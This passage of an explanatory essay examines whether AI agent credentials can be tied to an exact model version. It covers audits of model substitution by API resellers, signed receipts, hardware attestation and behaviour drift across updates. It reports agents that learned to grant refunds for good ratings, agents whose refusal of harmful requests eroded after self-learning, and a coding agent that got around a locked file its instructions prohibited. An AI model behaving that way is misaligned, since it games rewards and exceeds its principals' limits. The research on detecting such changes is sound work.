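People also leave things off such lists. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how often this happens in 714 public machine-learning projects, which use a tool that reruns a step only when a declared input changes. Across 38,083 recorded changes, relying on the declarations avoided 83.4 percent of the reruns. But after 3.3 percent of the changes, the tool reused a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this affected 31 percent of the projects. A manual check of 40 of these cases confirmed a missing dependency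 in 36.

The rates may not carry over from public research code to a company's purchasing agent. But the check would probably fail in the same way, because a monitor can't detect a change in something it isn't set up to track.

Suspending the grant after every unlisted change is cautious, but it could often interrupt the agent unnecessarily. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated rerunning everything after an unexplained change, they avoided only 45.3 percent of the reruns. Automatically listing the code that each step imports avoided 81.6 percent, and cut the share of changes with an outdated result to 0.4 percent. The firm could similarly have its deployment pipeline list the models, tools and instruction files that the agent loads, instead of asking an engineer to remember them. This still wouldn't reveal a change on the model provider's servers.

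Some changes will need a person's approval regardless of the pipeline's results. Qin and colleagues warn that people who have to sign too often will start signing as a ritual, and suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved. In the purchasing example, an engineer could sign for a tested release from the same provider, while a new provider or tool would still need the manager's approval.

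## Whether anyone can prove which model is acting

A rule that sends a tested release to an engineer and a new provider to the manager works only if someone can tell which model the agent is using. The same is true of every form of exact binding. The company that runs the model is best placed to know, but neither the firm nor the marketplace can easily verify what that company tells them.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't prove which model is acting. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited companies that sell access to many providers' models. They left out questions like "What is your model version?" because instructions hidden from the customer can easily change the answer.

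### Why a name is weak evidence

Providers change which model an alias points to, and they can do the same with a name that looks fixed. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Goswami's hash check would have missed the switch, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected it from outside the company and matched it to the public changelog.

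Faults can also change the answers a customer gets under the same model name. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

Even the right weights can behave differently from one host to another. Some hosts quantize a model, storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory and money. Hosts also choose the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, settings and hardware the same and tried five popular programs for running models. Benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points depending on the program.

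Supporters of exact binding therefore have to decide what "the exact model" covers. If the credential names only the weights, a change of this size can pass unnoticed. If it also names the serving software, routine server upgrades will invalidate it.

### What audits of model services have found

An auditor can check a service by comparing its answers with answers known to come from the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) did this for companies hosting Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They sent a set of questions to each endpoint (one model at one company's address) and used software to match the answers to the most similar known model. Lin, Wan and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as whether an answer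 was correct and how many reasoning steps it contained.

Another way is to watch an endpoint for changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the words the model returns.

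| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints at nine companies | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 189 endpoints at 10 companies | 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 53 endpoints for 23 days | 8 changed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 matched the wrong model, and 3 more matched the right one poorly |
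| Lin, Wan and colleagues | 10 gateways, nine of them offering GPT-5 | 13 to 97 percent of "GPT-5" answers looked like GPT-5, against 97 percent from OpenAI |

In the hourly tracking, the researchers found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change during a 90-day grant. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked some of the companies about suspected changes. None confirmed one, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

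A firm that buys directly from a large provider therefore seems to run less risk than one that uses a reseller. But the reseller audits compare resellers with the provider's own service, so they can't show whether the provider itself has changed anything.

A correct match isn't very reassuring either. At all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash was identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly there, compared with 84 percent through Google, and the researchers couldn't establish why. When they knew the true model, their matching software was fairly accurate. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions.

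### How a statistical test identifies a model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires the auditor to have a local copy of the advertised model, so the test works only for open-weight models.

1. The auditor sends the service an ordinary prompt and gets one answer.
2. The auditor runs the local copy on the same prompt many times, say 100.
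3. Software scores all 101 answers by how predictable their words were. At each position, the local model ranks every possible next word from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
4. The software finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If 60 of the 100 have lower scores, its position r is 0.60. The software breaks ties at random.
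5. The auditor repeats this with many prompts.

If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. With 200 prompts, about 20 positions should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Another model's answers will tend to bunch up, often at the less predictable end. To measure the bunching, the software sorts the n positions from smallest to largest and calculates

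ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the positions were evenly spaced. The auditor concludes that the models differ if identical models would produce an ω² this large less than 5 percent of the time.

The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest company can't easily recognize the test and send those prompts to the right model. Differences in settings, such as temperature, among honest companies are a harder problem. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the test to tolerate a range of legitimate settings, but the adjusted test failed to detect when a different model wrote a tenth of 200 short answers.

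Their own method gives each answer a score, z, which is how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than expected under the local model. The software picks a single temperature for the whole batch that brings the z scores closest to zero overall, which removes much of the effect of legitimate settings. It then flags the service if too many of 200 answers have a z above 3. The most it allows is five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

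When another company's model, DeepSeek's, wrote a tenth of the answers, the method caught the substitution practically every time. When the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, the method caught 33 percent of cases with short answers and 69 percent with long ones. When that earlier release ran on its developer's own platform, the method caught almost none of the cases with long answers.

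That is discouraging for binding credentials to an exact model version, because an update often replaces one release with the next. Moving an alias to a new release changes every answer rather than a tenth of them, which should usually be easier to detect, but Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates only up to 25 percent.

The alarms also don't closely match changes in the weights. One service that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79 to 99 percent of audits, while services running heavily quantized weights passed audits that used short answers.

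The test costs less than 16 cents for 200 requests and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so a firm could afford to run it every week. But if each test had a 5 percent chance of flagging an unchanged model, 13 weekly tests would have a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A firm that suspended agents after every alarm would stop about half of its unchanged agents at least once in the 90 days.

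### Noticing a change without naming the model

The firm can at least watch a closed model for changes. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, but on a few prompts two words are almost tied as the most likely next word, and either may appear. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) search for such prompts and record which words come up. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing.

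Checking every hour would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year for the fairly cheap models the researchers monitored. The method doesn't identify the model now running, and a hardware change could also trigger it. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word of output.

This would still help the purchasing firm, whose envelope lowers the agent's limits only when somebody notices that the alias now points to a different model version. An hourly check could alert the firm to the change.

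The marketplace can't run such a check because it doesn't send prompts to the firm's model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for outside auditors, who usually see only what an ordinary user sees and have to judge it afterwards. The marketplace has even less to judge, since it sees only an order for paper.

### A model withdrawn in one evening

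An event in June 2026 showed how little evidence outsiders have of which model is acting. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It had to disable both for all customers, while its other models remained available. An agent set to use Fable 5 therefore had to stop or switch to another model with almost no notice.

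Easton's *A US export directive swapped the model running me* describes one such move, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, in the agent's own voice. The only evidence of the new model was a field in the agent's online profile that its operator had typed in. Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm what happened to this agent. A reader could conclude from it that the agent was no longer running on Fable 5, but not which model had replaced it.

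Easton argues that evidence about the model has to accompany each message, because the model can change in the middle of a conversation.

### Signed receipts from the provider

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, gives the fullest description of such evidence. Before a provider puts a model into service, it hashes the weights and signs the result. It then creates a signing key for each installation of the model and signs a record that ties the key to those weights. From then on, the server signs a receipt for every answer. For the purchasing agent, a receipt might contain:

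```
{
  "model_id": "buyer-model",
  "model_version": "8.0",
  "weight_hash": "(hash of the weights in use)",
  "deployment_id": "eu-west-004",
  "key_id": "buyer-model-8.0-004",
  "request_hash": "(hash of the agent's prompt)",
  "output_hash": "(hash of the model's answer)",
  "timestamp": 1796079600,
  "nonce": "(unique number)",
  "sequence_number": 847293
}
```

The customer fetches the provider's public key, checks the signature and rejects any receipt that is more than about five minutes old or reuses an earlier receipt's unique number. Sharif proposes sending most of the receipt's information in the response headers, but the list of headers omits the version and the deployment, so a customer would have to get both elsewhere to check the signature.

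The draft also extends the chain of signatures back to the training data and includes a record of any quantization. But a signature on the training record doesn't prove that the claims in it are true, such as a claim that all the data was licensed.

Likewise, a receipt proves that the provider attributes an answer to a particular model, but the firm still has to trust the provider not to sign a false name. The firm can't recompute the hash of secret weights, but it can compare the hashes from days 29 and 31. If the provider is honest, a changed hash would show that the alias now points to a different model, which none of the checksums in the harness can show.

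Receipts are weaker evidence for the marketplace, because the firm's software stands between the model and the order. An unapproved model could choose what to buy, and the software could ask the approved model to repeat the order word for word. The receipt would be genuine, but it would show only which model wrote the text, not which model made the decision.

Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its answers in this way. The draft does not estimate how much computation signing would add, though one signature should take little compared with running a large model.

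Easton points out that a government can also compel a provider to sign something false, and therefore proposes that providers enter every receipt in an append-only public log, where missing receipts would leave visible gaps. The log wouldn't expose a provider that lied consistently. A public record of every answer's time and model would also reveal a good deal about customers unless the log was designed to hide their identities.

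### Evidence from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside it. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to present evidence from such hardware. The chip measures the protected environment, which in turn measures the agent's software and the model's weights. The agent doesn't report its own hash, so an attacker who controls the agent can't just supply the expected value.

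The evidence is a signed token with these main fields, which the draft calls claims. The last column is an assessment of what hardware could establish.

| Claim | Contents | Can the hardware measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| `ai-model-id` | The model's name | No, it is a label |
| `ai-model-hash` | A hash of the weights and architecture | Yes, if the model runs inside |
| `model-arch-digest` | A hash of the structure of the model's calculations | Yes, if the model runs inside |
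| `training-data-id`, `dp-epsilon` | The training dataset and a privacy setting used in training | No, training is over |
| `input-policy-digest` | A hash of the rules on input data | Yes, but not whether the rules are good |
| `data-retention-policy` | How long the agent keeps data | No, it is a promise |
| `owner-id` | The principal | No |
| `capabilities`, `allowed-apis` | What the agent can do and which services it may call | No, although software inside could enforce limits |
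| `ai-sbom-ref` | A reference to a list of the agent's other software | Partly |

The same token can contain both a measured hash and a promise that no one can verify, and a valid signature on the token doesn't make them equally reliable.

Messous handles agents with several models better than McGuinness, whose `agent_model` field names only the primary one. Messous gives each model its own entry, so the firm's token could list both the model that plans orders and the cheaper one that compares listings. If one entry fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy allows otherwise.

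The purchasing agent, however, calls a closed model on the provider's servers. For such models, Messous recommends including the model's name so that the verifier can compare it with a signed statement from the provider. The verifier is then again relying on the provider's own claim about the model.

To improve on this, the provider would have to run the model in protected hardware and give customers evidence of which model ran. Customers would then have to trust the chipmaker and whoever published the expected hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates protected hardware as a remedy for model substitution. Messous gives no running costs and names no closed-weight provider that offers such evidence.

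Both drafts are individual proposals with no endorsement from the IETF. Messous works at Huawei and Sharif at CyberSecAI. Individual drafts lapse after six months unless their authors replace them, so Messous's February 2026 version was due to expire on August 27 and Sharif's March version on October 2. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft describes the author's intention, not an IETF decision.

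### Proof that a particular model did the calculation

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a value that fixes them. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the weights, which makes this attractive for closed models.

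The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If the purchasing agent called such a model 20 times for an order and each proof took three minutes, the proofs would take an hour. Newer systems may well be faster. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, uses a special kind of hash to verify models with much less computation, but it still needs the provider's cooperation.

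A proof also doesn't establish that the committed weights belong to the model on the label. Someone has to vouch for that, probably the provider if the model is closed. After that, the provider can't switch to other weights without failing the check, whereas with a receipt it can lie about which model it ran.

| Method | What it proves | Who must be trusted | Closed-weight providers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
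| Signed receipt | The provider attributes this answer to this model | The provider | None as of March 2026, according to Sharif | One signature per answer; no published measurement in the draft |
| Protected hardware | The machine loaded weights with this hash | The chipmaker and whoever publishes the expected hash | Messous names none | Not stated in the draft |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Whoever links the commitment to the model's name | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) name none | Several minutes per proof in 2024 for a small model |

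### What would settle the question

The most practical next step would be for major providers to issue signed receipts for every answer, including those from a fallback model. The firm's authorization server could then require recent receipts before renewing a credential.

The agent's software would still choose which receipts to show and could leave out unfavorable ones. A provider could prevent this by signing an hourly list of every model version it had served to the firm's account and sending it directly to the authorization server. This would also require far fewer signatures. The list wouldn't show whether the firm had also used another provider, but that matters little if the firm itself is the one that wants to know.

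If the marketplace doesn't trust the firm, it needs stronger evidence. Protected hardware would have to cover both the agent's software and the model, so that the software couldn't attribute one model's decision to another. An independent inspector could check that the provider's signing keys work only with the stated weights.

Researchers could then test the whole arrangement by having providers change the models behind a few hundred test agents on secret dates. Providers would make some changes by pointing an alias to a different model and others by changing only the precision of the weights. The researchers would count how many changes the authorization servers caught within an hour and how many unchanged agents they stopped by mistake. Good results on both counts would remove the most serious practical objection to binding credentials to an exact model version.

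With such receipts, the authorization server would receive a new weight hash at the purchasing agent's next hourly renewal on day 31, even if the provider had moved an alias. It would then apply the limits for an untested release. The marketplace would accept an order for a 40-euro box of paper and refuse one for 240 euros until the new model had passed its trial purchases.

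## Whether a new version is a good sign of changed behavior

With signed receipts, the authorization server could detect that the purchasing agent has a new model, but not whether the new model shops differently, which is what the manager cares about. Exact binding relies on the version number to signal a change in behavior, but the number can change when nothing important has, or stay the same when something important has changed.

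We need to compare how often behavior that matters to the grant changes when the version changes with how often it changes when the version stays the same. If the two rates are close, a new version is a poor sign of changed behavior, even if new models often behave differently.

### Three models in the same role

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, swapped the model behind an agent and kept everything else the same. They used three open-weight models from different developers (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Each received the same task prompts, sampling settings, description of its role as a rule-abiding office assistant, and memories of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners.

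The researchers then put each agent through 96 test items covering 12 regulated fields:

1. They asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They described a situation and asked it to pick from a list of options. Most items added pressure, such as a deadline, a demanding manager or an argument that the rule didn't apply.
3. They challenged the agent's choice and recorded its final answer.

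Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment in step 1 from 1 to 5 and checked the final answer against the benchmark's list of compliant options. The agents faced every item five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. One condition repeated the test in a fresh session with the same model to measure how much the results vary by chance. Another condition removed the role description and memories.

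| Model | Complied after the challenge | Difference in a fresh session | Effect of the role and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemma | 97.1% | 0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | 0.2 points | +1.2 points |

Swapping GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The Gemma–DeepSeek result is weak because its interval barely excludes zero and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek could easily be chance.

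So at least one swap changed the agent's conduct, but only in about three decisions out of 100. Models with similar overall rates could also differ more in individual runs. GLM broke the rules in 6.2 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5 percent. If they failed on entirely different items, swapping one for the other would change the outcome in almost 12 percent of runs, but the overall rate would barely change.

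Asking the agents would not have revealed any of this, because their stated commitment scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run, even when they went on to break the rules. The fourth condition added a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values hadn't, and this made no significant difference to any model.

The main limitation for our question is that these swaps were between models from different developers, so they resemble the firm's switch to a new provider more than a routine update. The multiple-choice format also leaves out most of what an agent does during a task.

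### Successive releases of the same model

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping agent before and after a real model update. They built a mock online shop that showed the agent eight products in two rows, shuffled the products' positions and recorded which one it bought. While they were writing up their results, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they repeated some of the tests with the same products.

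The office lamp and the toilet paper that the agent chose most often both changed between the preview version and the new release. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top lowered the odds that the agent would buy it by about 7 percent with the preview version, but raised them by about 80 percent with the new release.

This is a change in exactly what the purchasing manager delegated, although it wouldn't have pushed any order over a spending limit. However, it is only one update, from a preview to a finished release. Newer models in the study made fewer mistakes when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand, so a check triggered by every new version will also block improvements.

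*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared coding agents running successive GPT releases on 110 programming tasks in the same harness. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. The paper also compared 60 pairs of agents that used different models in the same harness and solved nearly the same share of tasks. In 96.7 percent of these pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three of six measures of how they worked. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed that much only 0.78 percent of the time.

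Many of these differences wouldn't matter to a principal. Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.9 percent of its file reads with a command that displays selected lines, and Opus 5 made 57.7 percent that way. Someone who authorized the agent to fix bugs probably doesn't care which command it uses to read files. A new version is an excellent sign of some measurable change in behavior but a worse sign of a change the principal would object to, and these studies don't show how much worse.

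### Changes while the model stays the same

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that keep learning after deployment. One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarized lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and received them in later prompts. The share of harmful code requests it refused then fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent, though the model was the same.

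The change can also be sudden. Between rounds 50 and 60 of a simulated customer service job, an agent that had behaved steadily granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. Shao and colleagues used only 10 test questions at each check, so their result shows how one event can change an agent but not how common such events are.

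Rearranging an agent's steps had a similar effect. The researchers used software to optimize a coding agent's workflow, and the resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, apparently because the last step favored detailed answers even when they were harmful.

Exact binding would detect some self-modification. Agents that retrained their own models also became less safe, but retraining changes the hash of the weights. An agent that writes itself a new tool changes its tool list, which Zhou's verifier checks. Changes to memory are a larger problem because neither Zhou's hash nor Goswami's covers memory.

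Even one line of text can matter more than the choice of model. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues added the sentence "The user is price sensitive" to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4. A 10 percent price cut raised a product's odds of selection by about 20 percent without the sentence and about 81 percent with it. This difference is much larger than those they found among the three companies' models under the original instructions. Goswami's hash would change if the sentence were added to the agent's standing instructions, but not if it were added to a saved note.

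Changes to tools can also change the outcome. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a 2026 test in which a tool's default recipient changed while calls from GPT-5.6 Sol were waiting for permission. All 12 calls had the new effect, though the model and the text of the calls stayed the same. In *Experience Rot* (2026), a calendar service renamed a field from `attendees` to `guests`. Agents that had learned the old name tended to keep using it, and across such changes outdated experience cut success to 23 percent. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded.

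Behavior can also shift under an unchanged model name. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment after about seven weeks and found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row's advantage grew from about 41 percent higher odds to 93 percent. They didn't establish the cause.

A new model can also use the agent's old memories differently. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models answer questions from each other's notes. One model was 9.91 percentage points more accurate with the other's notes than with its own, while the other was 13.28 points less accurate. When the models stored facts in a fixed format, the swap made almost no difference. A firm that tests a new purchasing model with an empty memory could therefore miss problems that appear when the model reads its predecessor's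 notes.

### Counting false alarms and missed changes

The best real figures on false alarms come from tool updates. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. Asking for approval after every change to an existing tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests, 807 of them for a new title or description alone. At least 76 changes, or about one for every 26 requests, gave the agent a new or wider choice over something sensitive, such as where data goes or which program runs its commands.

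Some of the other changes may matter too, since a rewritten description can influence a model. But asking only when a tool's inputs allow something new, or when the software can't rule this out, would have cut the requests to 645. Like ETDI, neither approach detects new behavior if the tool's definition stays the same.

No comparable figures exist for whole agents, so the numbers below are invented. They cover 100 updates to agents like the firm's. A relevant change is one the manager would want to know about.

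| Kind of update (invented numbers) | Updates | Relevant changes | Exact binding | Tool-manifest binding | Deployment binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version under a new name | 20 | 12 | Suspends | Continues | Continues |
| Alias moved to a new model | 5 | 3 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Edited instructions | 25 | 5 | Suspends | Continues | Continues |
| Changed tool definition | 20 | 4 | Suspends | Suspends | Continues |
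| New memories or saved rules | 30 | 6 | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Exact binding here uses a hash of the model's name, the instructions and the tool definitions, while tool-manifest binding covers only the tools. Adding up the rows gives:

| Binding (invented numbers) | Suspensions | Needless suspensions | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 65 | 44 | 9 |
| Tool manifest | 20 | 16 | 26 |
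| Deployment | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Exact binding catches 21 changes that deployment binding misses, but causes 44 needless suspensions. It is worthwhile if missing a change is more than about twice as harmful as a needless suspension, and if whoever reviews the suspended agent would spot the problem.

In this example, a changed hash is a poor sign of changed behavior. Relevant changes make up 32 percent of the updates that change the hash and 26 percent of those that don't, because many harmless edits to instructions and tools also change it. A credential that named only the model would be more selective, with 12 of its 20 suspensions justified, but it would miss 18 relevant changes.

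### Ask again, or limit the damage

Supporters of asking the principal again can argue that the unpredictable effects of a new version are reason enough to ask. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes a fresh validation. One reason is that a monitor trained on the old model's behavior may no longer have a meaningful baseline. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that provider updates could improve or break systems they hadn't changed.

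A new model may also ignore a limit that the old one respected. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents would get around a locked file. When written project instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

This is a good reason to test the agent after a model change, but a weaker reason to ask the purchasing manager, who would see little more than a new name.

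Those who prefer limits on effects reply that approving a model doesn't settle how the agent will behave, since its memory and instructions can change the next day. Zhang and Zhang explicitly don't want a new approval dialog after every model update. They think a change matters if it can influence an action that the grant controls. The situation can also matter more than the model. Lim and Neo scored how far agents exceeded their instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. A given model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 between its best and worst scenarios, while models in the same scenario differed by at most 0.43.

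The firm's spending cap holds in all these cases, but a cap doesn't reveal changes in behavior. In the customer service case, a limit on total refunds would have contained the loss without showing that the agent had started giving money away for good ratings. To notice a change like that, the firm also needs to test its agent regularly, both when it adopts a new model and between model changes.

### The measurement that would settle it

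Zhang and Zhang haven't yet measured how often an agent changes so much that its grant no longer fits. Researchers could find out by following a few hundred working agents for a year. Every week, they would give the same test tasks to a copy of each agent with its current memory, instructions and tools, and record purchase quality along with the four measures Zhang and Zhang propose. The principals would decide beforehand which differences matter, such as paying 5 percent more for the same paper. Repeated runs of unchanged agents would show how much of the variation is due to chance, and providers would have to disclose when they changed the model behind an existing name.

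A test would need about 620 independent decisions from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 97.1 to 93.8 percent, the biggest difference that Kang and colleagues found. A firm's 20 trial purchases would be too few, because a model that makes a mistake in 6.2 percent of decisions would complete all 20 without a mistake about 28 percent of the time.

Researchers could then compare the weeks when an agent's model version changed with the weeks when it didn't. If relevant changes in behavior appeared in 60 percent of the weeks with a version change and 5 percent of the others, a new version would be a good reason to hold the agent's larger orders. If the figures were 15 and 12 percent, the firm would do better to test the agent on a fixed schedule.

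## How earlier software systems handled updates

Until someone runs that study, the best guide may be how security engineers have handled updates to ordinary programs. They have tied a program's access to its exact code, the company that signs the code, or a list of permissions, and each choice has had drawbacks.

### Sealing a secret to a program or to its signer

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, which is one kind of trusted execution environment. The enclave's contents disappear when it shuts down, so the program has to encrypt anything it wants to keep, such as a password, and save it to disk. Intel calls this sealing. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, describe two identities on which the processor can base the encryption key:

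- MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's initial code and data, their position in memory and their security settings.
- MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, typically the company that built it. Every enclave that company signs with the same key has the same MRSIGNER.

Suppose version 1 of a program seals a password for the marketplace using MRENCLAVE. Version 2 gets a different key and can't read the password, so whoever supplied it has to check version 2 and send the password again. Anati and colleagues recommend sealing with MRENCLAVE when nobody should use the old data after a vulnerability is discovered. Their example is a login credential, which the service can revoke and replace.

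If version 1 sealed the password under the signer's identity (MRSIGNER), version 2 can get the same key and read the password without contacting anyone. The simplest sealing function in Intel's developer kit uses MRSIGNER by default (Intel, 2016), so secrets stay readable after updates unless the developer chooses otherwise.

Sealing to the signer creates a risk of its own. If version 1 had a security hole, an attacker could reinstall version 1 and use the hole to read secrets that version 2 had saved. SGX prevents this with a security version number (SVN), which the signer raises when a release fixes a security problem. An enclave specifies an SVN when it requests a key, and the processor rejects any number higher than the enclave's own. An enclave with SVN 4 can therefore open secrets sealed under SVN 3 and reseal them under SVN 4, but an enclave with SVN 3 can't get the newer key, even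 though the same company signed both.

Several releases with different features can share an SVN, so the signer decides which updates matter for security. The protection covers only newly sealed secrets. If an attacker kept a copy of the old sealed file, version 1 could still open it.

### Why firmware updates lock people out

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in many computers. As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it, and the chip adds the measurement to a register:

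new value = hash(old value, hash(next component))

A register's final value depends on every measured component and on the order in which they were measured. Disk-encryption software can set the chip to release the disk's key only if certain registers have the same values as when the software sealed the key. A thief who alters the startup software on a stolen laptop therefore can't unlock the disk.

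But a manufacturer's firmware update also alters the startup software, and the chip can't distinguish it from an attack. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists firmware upgrades and docking a laptop among the events that can lock a disk protected by BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows. The user then has to enter a 48-digit recovery password. Microsoft warns that people without their recovery key will lose data or have to reinstall Windows.

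The usual solution is to suspend BitLocker before the update. Windows then leaves a key on the disk that Microsoft describes as unencrypted and unprotected, so anyone who took the disk then could read it. After the update, BitLocker seals the disk's key to the new measurements. Windows suspends BitLocker automatically for firmware that arrives through Windows Update, but users have to do it themselves for some other updates. One setting keeps protection off until someone turns it back on.

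Nobody has to check that the new firmware is good. The same is true of new agent versions when a deployment pipeline registers each one automatically.

### Approving new states with a signature

*Brave New Trusted Boot World* (Poettering, 2022) describes a way for Linux computers to avoid this. The disk's key is tied to a public key used to verify that new measurements are approved, rather than to one particular measurement.

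1. The operating system's vendor packs the startup software into one file. It calculates the value that register 11 will have after a computer loads the file, and signs that value.
2. When a user sets up disk encryption, the software seals the disk's key under a policy that names the vendor's public key.
3. Each time the computer starts, the TPM checks that register 11 matches a value the vendor has signed. If it does, the chip releases the disk's key.

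Each update includes its own signed value, so the user doesn't have to do anything. The policy attached to the disk's key never changes.

The drawback is that old signatures stay valid too. A developer on a TPM mailing list raised this problem in *how to upgrade the TPM access control policy*. Poettering's solution resembles Intel's SVN. The TPM keeps a counter that can only go up, and the vendor's signature for each release is valid only for a certain range of the counter. In Poettering's example, release 5.1 turns out to have a serious security flaw, and release 5.3 fixes it:

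| Release | Counter range | After the computer has started 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 100 to 120 | Can't unlock the disk |
| 5.2 | 100 to 121 | Can still unlock the disk |
| 5.3 | 121 to 122 | Can unlock the disk |

The computer has to raise its counter to 121 before version 5.3 can unlock the disk. After that, version 5.1 can never unlock it again. Nobody had implemented this part of the design when Poettering described it in October 2022.

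Poettering recommends that a vendor use a separate signing key for each operating system, because anything signed with a widely used key can open a secret tied to that key. The design also uses different registers for the vendor's software, the administrator's settings and the computer's own identity. An agent's credential could similarly separate the provider's model, the engineers' instructions and the firm. But Poettering only had a method for handling updates to the vendor's software, not yet to the administrator's settings.

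The computer can also update the list of acceptable measurements itself. openSUSE's *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026) explains the Linux distribution's move to a tool that does this. But the tool's manual, quoted in ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd cryptenroll* (2025), warns that a firmware update will make the old policy fail and advises users to relax the firmware check first, which is similar to suspending BitLocker.

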